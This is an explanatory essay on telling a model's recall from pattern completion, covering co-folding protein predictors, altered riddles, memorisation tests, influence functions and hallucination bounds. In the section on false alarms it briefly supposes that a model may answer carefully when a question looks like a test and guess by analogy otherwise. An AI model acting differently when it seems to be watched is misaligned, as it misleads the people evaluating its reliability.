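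These scores compare later predictions with the program's own first prediction, so they measure how far the predictions moved but not whether they were right. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with experimental measurements instead. AlphaFold 3 and a newer program, Boltz-2, had limited accuracy in predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, especially for the most disruptive mutations.

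A correct answer about an exception is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a model can memorise a famous exception and still apply the general rule everywhere else. Obscure exceptions therefore make better questions.

### Cases that cannot exist

Like an omen about a lunar eclipse on day 20 of a lunar month, an answer about an impossible case can't rest on an observation. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) created such cases for AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four programs that predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein.

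Their main example was the protein CDK2, which has a pocket that holds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three altered versions of the protein, each with a different set of replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. They then ran physics simulations to test whether ATP would stay in the pocket.

| Pocket | Replacement | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
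| Unaltered | None | 0.61 |
| Emptied | The smallest building block, glycine | 0.42 |
| Packed | A bulky one, phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Inverted | Ones with very different size and polarity | 0.00 |

ATP can't stay in the packed or inverted pocket. Yet RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the packed pocket, and the other two programs placed it nearby. In the inverted pocket, the programs kept ATP in roughly its original position. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

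The training data included ATP in CDK2, so the programs might have memorised that pair. But three of the four behaved the same way with a drug-like molecule in the protein MEK1, a pair that was not in their training data.

All four programs left ATP in the emptied pocket. This may be a reasonable prediction rather than the same mistake, because ATP also stayed bound there 42% of the time in the simulation.

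The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-molecule pairs. After each kind of change, it kept the molecule in the same position in more than half of the pairs it had originally predicted correctly. Among high-confidence predictions, 42% to 52% of the altered pairs had the molecule in its original position, compared with 78% of the unaltered pairs. The changes affected the program's predictions, but if other proteins behave like CDK2, the figure for packed and inverted pockets should be close to zero.

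Masters and colleagues think this happens because most of these programs look up related sequences and known structures before making a prediction. Changing a few building blocks probably doesn't affect what the search finds, so the program receives almost the same input as before. It then bases its answer on data about related proteins and hardly at all on the altered pocket.

A program can also respond too strongly. In another test, the researchers attached small chemical groups to glucose one at a time to make it fit its pocket less well. In the simulation, glucose was still bound 81% of the time with one group attached, but only 6% with two. Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but according to their simulation it came one step too early.

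Evidence on the newer Boltz-2 is mixed. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports tests in which changing the pocket had little effect on the model's output, but also a case in which the model did not repeat an error from its training data. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), Boltz-2 placed one small molecule in a protein's ATP pocket 99.97% of the time. When the researchers added a second molecule, that rate fell to 0.0024%, and Boltz-2 correctly placed the first molecule in a different pocket. But it did not reproduce the protein movement that makes room for the molecule there.

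### Familiar problems with one decisive change

A model can solve a well-known problem by recalling the answer. Changing a detail so that the old answer no longer fits shows whether the model is relying on recall. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

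Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. They solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and in 90.8% of their errors on the altered ones they answered as if there were a trick. The 100 people in the study solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Overall, the models scored 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so a single average would have hidden the difference.

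The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost exactly.

| Model | Riddles reproduced | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
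| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. When a model's reproduction of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

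Recall doesn't have to cause this error. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones. Among the other eight models, the three that reproduced the fewest riddles did best on the altered versions.

These results apply to quick answers. The researchers asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation and ran every model without extended reasoning. A model that works through the problem first might account for the cowboy leaving on Monday.

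### New questions and new rules

A model can make accurate predictions without having learned the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of the variation it explained) above 0.9999. The researchers then asked it a new question, which was how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is

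*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

This test needs more access to the model than the others, because the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of the true force. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the model's answers. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not include distance. The search itself works, because it found Newton's law all five times when the researchers replaced the model with a simple method that copies the most similar known cases and gave that method the true masses, positions and velocities.

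An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which could have made the task unfair. The researchers therefore gave the model two true forces for each test system, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on 100 examples. A model that represents the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Yet the trained model's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the board, the wrong boards often had the same legal moves as the right one. The models had apparently learned which moves were legal without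 learning the whole position.

The failure with planets partly depended on how the researchers had set up the model. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, which the model at first treated as unrelated symbols. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used ordinary numbers instead. When their transformer could see only the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly. When it could see 100 positions, it instead encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, and its predictions were more accurate. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses is also true, so a model that fails a test for one law may have learned another that the test doesn't detect.

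Models do better when the prompt states the rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which reasons before it answers. They gave the models no example sentences and ran each task 50 times on each model.

In one task, the language consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English. As a control, the researchers put the same list of pairs in a prompt that asked for an ordinary English story. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the text, after the researchers removed comments and anything else that wasn't part of the story.

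| Model | English story | English story, with the list in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

These models were therefore not just repeating letters from the prompt. Llama, the only model tested that was not later trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the last two conditions.

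Another task was to translate between two invented languages. Both use the same tense endings, but each ending marks a different tense in each language. For example, *-qw* marks the past in one and the future in the other, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. Changing the endings correctly was one of about 15 requirements. Every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did. A harder version used mainly numbers and punctuation, and the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

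The researchers also checked whether the models could have memorised the answers. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about the symbol for a space, which appeared up to four times in a collection, in unrelated contexts. They then tried 12 versions of the translation prompts on a program that predicts the next word from word sequences in those collections. It produced a correct piece of the answer only once, and not in the right order.

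This search is most convincing for OLMo, because its training text is public. The exact translations came from Qwen, whose training text isn't public. Still, it is very unlikely that anyone had published these languages and their translations.

The study is good evidence that extrapolation can be sound abstraction. The models could derive these sentences from the rule, though no training text contained data about them. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show that this can happen, not to measure how often it does. The result also provides little evidence about questions of fact, since a model that can apply a new timetable rule to Damson may still be unable to give the actual departure time of Damson's ferry.

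### Comparing the spread of values

The Venus scheme's constant gaps stand out because the real planet's gaps vary so much. The same comparison can reveal a scheme in a model's answers. The tester asks for one quantity in many cases, once per case, and compares the standard deviation of the answers with that of real records.

Suppose that at 50 harbours, the first summer ferry leaves on average an hour earlier than the first winter one, with a standard deviation of 18 minutes. A model's answers for the same harbours have the same average but a standard deviation of only 4 minutes. The model has probably applied "an hour earlier" almost everywhere. With 50 values, chance typically changes a standard deviation by about 10%, which is too little to explain the difference.

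Asking about the same harbour 50 times would not work, because it would mostly measure how randomly the model chooses its words. A user can increase that randomness without giving the model any new data.

A small spread can also result from weak data. The best estimate is then close to the average, so good estimates vary less than the true values. If a model makes the best possible use of its data, the standard deviation of its estimates divided by that of the true values equals the correlation between the two. Here the ratio is 4/18, or 0.22, so even if the model is estimating as well as it can, it has very little information about individual harbours.

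Answers can have a realistic spread and still be wrong. The Venus omens, for example, are irregular but corrupt. Feldman and colleagues found that ESMFold's predictions change much more than AlphaFold 3's when a protein's sequence changes. With 40% of one protein changed, ESMFold's prediction scored 0.29 for similarity to its original prediction, while AlphaFold 3's scored 0.75. It is still unknown whether ESMFold's new shapes are correct. If the spread looks realistic, the next step is to compare individual answers with the records.

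### False alarms

Sometimes the facts do follow the pattern. Related proteins in nature often have the same fold even when 40% of their sequences differ, so AlphaFold 3's tendency to predict the same fold when a sequence changes is a sensible default for natural proteins. It became suspicious only because the researchers had chosen changes that should damage the fold. Before concluding that a model is just completing a pattern, a tester needs independent evidence that the facts depart from that pattern.

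An ambiguous question can make a reasonable answer look wrong. In the altered cowboy riddle, the horse could still be called Sunday, with the cowboy leaving on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues originally planned to accept one answer per riddle, but later accepted others that were logically valid. This change in scoring raised people's score on the genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. Under both scoring methods, the models scored much higher on genuine riddles than on altered ones. A question about a non-existent harbour is also ambiguous, because a model may take it as an invitation to make something up. The tester can avoid this by telling the model that "there is no such ferry" is an acceptable answer.

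Models may also recognise trick questions. A model that treats a plain question as a trick can get it wrong, as many did with the altered riddles, even though it would answer the same question correctly in another setting. A model may also answer carefully when a question looks like a test and fill gaps by analogy the rest of the time, so that the test makes it look more reliable than it is. Mixing the test questions with ordinary ones and using everyday wording makes both errors less likely.

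A model can pass every question about impossible cases by always denying that the case exists, so the test should include obscure real cases and count how many the model wrongly rejects. The questions also need to be new. Fascendini and colleagues have published all 30 pairs of riddles with their answers, so a later model may solve the altered versions from memory.

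## Comparing an output with the training data

Someone who can search a model's training text doesn't have to rely on its answers alone. If the model gives 7:00 as Damson's first summer ferry, a tester can look for that departure in the text. The check has four steps:

1. Search for the claim in the model's own words.
2. Search for close variants, such as paraphrases, translations and tables that contain the same fact.
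3. Estimate how likely the model was to make the claim without any of this text.
4. Find out whether the matching text influenced the output.

The third step is easy to skip. If the tester finds Damson's timetable in the training text, that does not show that the model learned 7:00 from it, because the clerk at her desk also wrote 7:00 and she had never seen the notice.

### Searching the training text

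Most searches of this kind use open models such as OLMo, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data along with the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights every passage in an OLMo answer that also appears word for word in that data. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

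OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which indexes the training text with a *suffix array*. The array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. Finding a phrase by repeatedly halving a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps, and the number of matching entries is the number of times the phrase occurs. If the whole phrase never occurs, the search ends where the phrase would have been, and one of the two entries on either side shares the longest opening with it. The tool can therefore find the longest match starting at any point in an answer with a single lookup.

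OLMoTrace looks for matches between a model's answer and its training data. It keeps the matches that are long and contain rare words, and ranks the source documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating training documents that match an answer as its cause or as support for it. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same calculation appears in its training data, but the model may still have calculated the number itself.

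An exact search also misses text that differs slightly from the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code. OLMoTrace could still trace snippets of 7 tokens, but it did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

Small differences also matter when testing the model's output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14% chance of continuing with the exact text, but a 36% chance of producing one of three versions that matched it exactly or nearly. Counting near matches also raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could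 reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

To find whether the training data states a fact, it is usually better to search for documents that mention both things the fact connects, such as Damson and its ferry, and then read them, since many won't state the fact itself. The search should also cover other languages, because an answer in English can draw on a document in Spanish.

### The matched comparison

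A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorised it. In an extreme case from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages that were in the prompt, and it repeated 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others equally well. Their next case is less obvious. Researchers in an earlier study had searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and had taken success as a sign of memory. The same method also made Llama 2 produce a remark from the 2026 basketball finals, which took place long after the model's training had ended.

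The remedy is a *matched comparison*. The tester runs the same procedure on passages from the training data and on passages the model can't have seen. The unseen passages, or controls, should have the same kind of source, format and length as the training passages. They show how often a capable model succeeds just because the text is predictable.

Cooper and colleagues turn this into a *conformal test*, which lets the tester choose in advance how often it may wrongly flag an unseen passage as memorised. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model gives to its exact ending. With *N* controls, the test calculates

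*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1),

and flags the passage if *p* is no higher than the chosen rate.

Suppose a model's training data include last year's harbour guide, and a tester uses 19 entries from a new guide, published after the training ended, as controls. The three highest control scores are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 10%.

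| Entry in the old guide | Score | Controls at least as high | *p* | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.40 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Yes |
| Birch | 0.20 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Yes |
| Cedar | 0.08 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | No |

An entry has to score above the second-highest control, 0.12. If the model had never seen the Birch entry, that entry would be like the 19 controls and equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It would therefore come first or second only 10% of the time, however the scores are distributed. With 19 controls, this false-positive rate can't go below 1/20, or 5%, so a stricter test needs more controls.

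Suppose that 50 of 200 old entries pass, or 25%. Predictability alone would account for about 10%, so the model has memorised an estimated 15%, or 30 entries. The test can't identify which of the 50 they are.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage, had it continue with the most probable token at every step, and counted exact matches.

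| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Seen passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 24% | 5% |

The model therefore reproduced unseen 10-token endings about a quarter as often as seen ones. An experimenter who tested only seen passages would have credited memory with matches that predictability could explain, even though those passages were all in the training data. Longer endings are much better evidence of memory. The 0.04% comes from a single unseen passage, which turned out to have a source in the training data.

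Such contamination is common, because new pages reuse old text. It makes the test too cautious, since a control that the model has memorised raises the threshold for counting other passages as memorised. When the researchers scored the 50-token endings by probability, they found 12 contaminated controls. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorised endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. Cooper and colleagues use this point to dispute Morris and colleagues' conclusion that models can produce text they haven't memorised. Morris and colleagues had not removed near-copies of training text from the passages they counted as unseen.

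Poor matching is more dangerous because it can cause the opposite error. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test flags too many passages. The false-positive rate also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false alarms.

A model may still have memorised a passage that fails the test. For single books, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score in a newer book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts, so judging by sampled answers alone would miss most of what the model has memorised.

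The same comparison works for facts. Suppose a model gives the right summer time for 80% of harbours whose timetables were in its training data, and for 65% of similar harbours whose timetables came out later. The model can then get most of its correct answers without data about the particular harbour, so finding Damson's timetable in the training text is only weak evidence that the model's answer came from it.

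### Influence functions

The fourth step asks whether a matching document changed the output. In principle, a developer could remove the document, train the model again and compare the results, but this would take a full training run for every document. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model:

influence = *g*<sub>output</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>document</sub>.

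Each *g* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on a text changes as each parameter changes. *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training error curves around the parameters' trained values.

A model with two parameters shows what *H* does. Let the output's gradient be (1, 1), document A's (2, 0) and document B's (0, 2). Multiplying the output's gradient by each document's, number by number, and adding the results gives 2 for both documents. But if the curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, A's influence is 2/2 = 1 and B's is 2/0.5 = 4. The rest of the training data constrain the first parameter more, so document A could change it less than document B could change the second.

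For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) states that ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much compute as training the model.

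Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 5 million documents and two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

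The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a procedure instead. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that explained the calculation in code or formulas were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

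So a model can have good evidence for how to work out an answer without any document that contains the answer. The invented-language study also supports this. The main weakness of the study by Ruis and colleagues is that it sampled only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that did contain the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and these documents didn't rank highly.

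That study assumed that influence functions find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained a second model without them. For questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

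With the best method, removed sentences made up 86% of the ten most influential sentences for one construction but only 30% for another. A keyword search scored 100% on the second. For facts, the best method reached at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. For the capital of France, an example would be a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France. Such a sentence can make "Paris" a more probable answer without being evidence that Paris is the capital.

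The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models. It estimates the influence of one document at a time, so it can miss the effect of a group of documents that repeat the same fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. A high score is therefore a good reason to read a document, but not proof that the model used it.

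### Training again without the evidence

A more reliable test is to change the training text and repeat part of the training. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo 2, whose developers have published saved copies from different stages of training. The researchers picked facts the model had just learned, went back to the previous copy, and replaced documents in the next stretch of training data if they mentioned both terms in the fact, such as "Paris" and "France".

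After this change, the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that level only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the text. Other facts were hardly affected. The documents with both names therefore helped, but the model was also using something else, perhaps documents from earlier in its training.

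Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment closes this gap because they trained the second model from scratch. Their first Wikipedia model got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, or about 660. For each of these 660 facts, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of the fact. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The second model got 17.3% of the 3,221 facts right. It missed 261 of the facts the first model had gotten right but still got about 400 of them, along with about 160 that the first model had missed.

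The gains occur because filtering can also make wrong answers less likely. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can make a model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the Czech capital, so it answers "Prague" instead. The 400 surviving facts are more relevant here. Some may have survived because the filter missed sentences, but Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work that attributes such answers to related facts and to general expectations about which answers are likely. Answers produced that way are extrapolations that happen to be true. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the changes.

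Removing text can also harm a model simply by leaving it less to learn from. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this with another model, trained after deleting random sentences but none that mentioned the people or things in the test.

### Facts that occur only once

A tester can also use the training text to estimate how often a model will have to guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can learn only from data about the particular case. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the earlier paper contrasts these with systematic facts, such as the date of an eclipse, which follow from a rule.

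Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, all of them true:

| People | Statements about each | Total statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 800 | 2 | 1,600 |
| 300 | 24 | 7,200 |

How likely is the next such statement to concern someone whose birthday is not in the text? The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by the total number of statements:

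1,200 / 10,000 = 12%.

To see why, suppose one of the 10,000 statements is hidden at random. There is a 12% chance that its fact is missing from the other 9,999, because 1,200 of the statements give a fact that occurs only once. The number of such facts therefore measures how much is missing from the data, though the model may still state those 1,200 birthdays correctly.

When the model writes its own birthday statements, Kalai and Vempala assume that it is *calibrated*. This means that if we group possible statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is about as common in the model's output as in real text. Because 12% of real statements are about birthdays the model hasn't seen, a calibrated model must give about 12% of its probability to statements about unseen birthdays. It has no basis for choosing among 365 dates, so it gets nearly all of these birthdays wrong, and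 about 12% of its statements are false.

The full result subtracts a few terms from this figure. One is the model's calibration error. Another allows for chance in the estimate, and in one of Kalai and Vempala's proofs it is

3 × √(ln(4/δ) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of statements and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 10,000 statements and a 5% risk, this is about 6 percentage points, and for a million statements about 0.6. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated program whose error rate is close to the estimate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

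The argument also assumes that the training statements are a random sample of the statements the model will later have to make, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that the unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala also need the unseen facts to be roughly equally common. Otherwise, their minimum shrinks as the training text grows and eventually becomes zero. In the experiments of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the size of the effect varied a lot between models and data sets, so the estimate is better for comparing kinds of facts than for predicting an exact error rate.

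The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument by relating how often a model writes false statements to how often it misjudges whether a statement is true. The test of judgement contains half true and half false statements, and the model's own probabilities determine which it accepts. According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, the rate of false statements a model writes is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus terms for calibration. For a model that misjudges 6% of the test statements, the lower bound is therefore 12%, before subtracting those terms.

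A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". If 1,000 questions cover the same mix of people as the training text, about 120 concern birthdays that don't appear in it. If the model answers those too, it is guessing and will get nearly all of them wrong. Declining them means the model is no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it gives no probability to unseen birthdays, but this is better for the user.

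### Closed data and failed searches

Developers of most leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't search it. Searching the web is a poor substitute, because a page online today may not have been in the training data. A tester can still make a matched comparison if they have good reason to think that a particular text was included and know when the training data end, as with *The Da Vinci Code*. But they also need the probability the model assigns to each token, or a very large number of samples.

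Even when the training data is open, finding a passage in it is weak evidence that the model retained the passage. OLMo 2's training data contained all 5,000 of the older Wikipedia passages, but the model reproduced fewer than 1% of their 50-token endings. A model may also retain a passage and still base its answer on a more common pattern, as the networks did with the exceptions to "echo".

A model may have had evidence for a claim even if a search of its training data doesn't find that claim. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each one, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the construction and used influence functions to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then trained new models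 without those 60,000 sentences. In all 15 cases and for all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

Many of the 60,000 sentences shared part of the construction's structure, but a search for the construction itself would have found few of them. Such indirect evidence can be enough for a model to apply a grammar rule correctly in a new sentence, but it helps much less with an arbitrary fact, such as the time on the notice at Damson.

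## What a model's internal activity can and cannot reveal

Finding Damson's timetable in the training text doesn't show that the model used it. Researchers can look for signs that it did in the model's internal activity, either by reading the activity with a small classifier, called a *probe*, or by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use them on open models such as Llama but not on most leading ones.

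### How a probe works

As a transformer reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. This list is the token's *hidden state*. To train a probe, researchers ask the model many questions with known answers, mark each of its answers right or wrong, and record a hidden state, for example at the last token before the answer. The simplest probe multiplies each number *h* in the list by a weight *w* and adds the results:

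score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *b* and the weights until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then try the probe on answers that they kept out of its training.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an *AUROC*. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines this as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

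A probe can score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Suppose a test mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can then separate the two groups just by detecting that a question mentions 2025, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper therefore compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic and length, and counts only the probe's advantage over that classifier. *PARALLAX* (2026) similarly warns about tests in which the label can be predicted from the wording alone.

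Researchers can also compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning still separated right answers from wrong ones in this comparison, but across different questions they added little to what question difficulty already predicted.

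### Blocking attention to the subject

Researchers can test what a model's answer depends on by blocking part of the model, whereas a probe finds only a correlation. For example, when a model is given the prompt "The name of the father of Barack Obama is", early layers gather information about Obama at the tokens of his name, according to Geva and colleagues (2023). In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, and later layers pick out the detail that the prompt asks for. To test this, researchers can block only the attention from the last token to the name and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after.

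One measure of the change is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *p* is the probability of a word before blocking, *q* its probability afterwards and *m* the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where Σ means adding up over all words. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model gives 7:00 a probability of 90% as the time of Damson's first summer ferry, and the probability falls to 10% when researchers block attention to the name "Damson". If the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.53 bits. For another harbour, the probability falls only from 30% to 20%, and the divergence is 0.01 bits. The Damson answer depends heavily on the name, while the other answer is mostly what the model would give for any harbour.

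But an answer can depend on the harbour's name without depending on data about the summer ferry. The clerk who subtracts an hour from Damson's winter time also needs to know which harbour it is.

### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used this test to sort models' errors. The researchers asked two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They drew the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and checked the answers against it. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured the divergence. If it was above the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination*, meaning that a strong learned association with the person had caused it. They called the other errors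 *unassociated hallucinations*.

| Llama's answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29% |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 11% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 60% |

If a model has no information about a Brenda Johnston, the output "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" is an unassociated hallucination. Cheang and colleagues illustrate associated hallucinations with Barack Obama and Chicago, which many texts mention together. They present "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct answer based on this association and "Obama was born in Chicago" as a false one. Both statements are false: Obama was born in Honolulu, studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. The mistake shows how easily people can take this kind of error for knowledge. The example is only an illustration, since the data contain no questions about where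 people studied or were born.

The researchers then tested how well five signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the three probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested every signal on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
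| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| How often people look up the person on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

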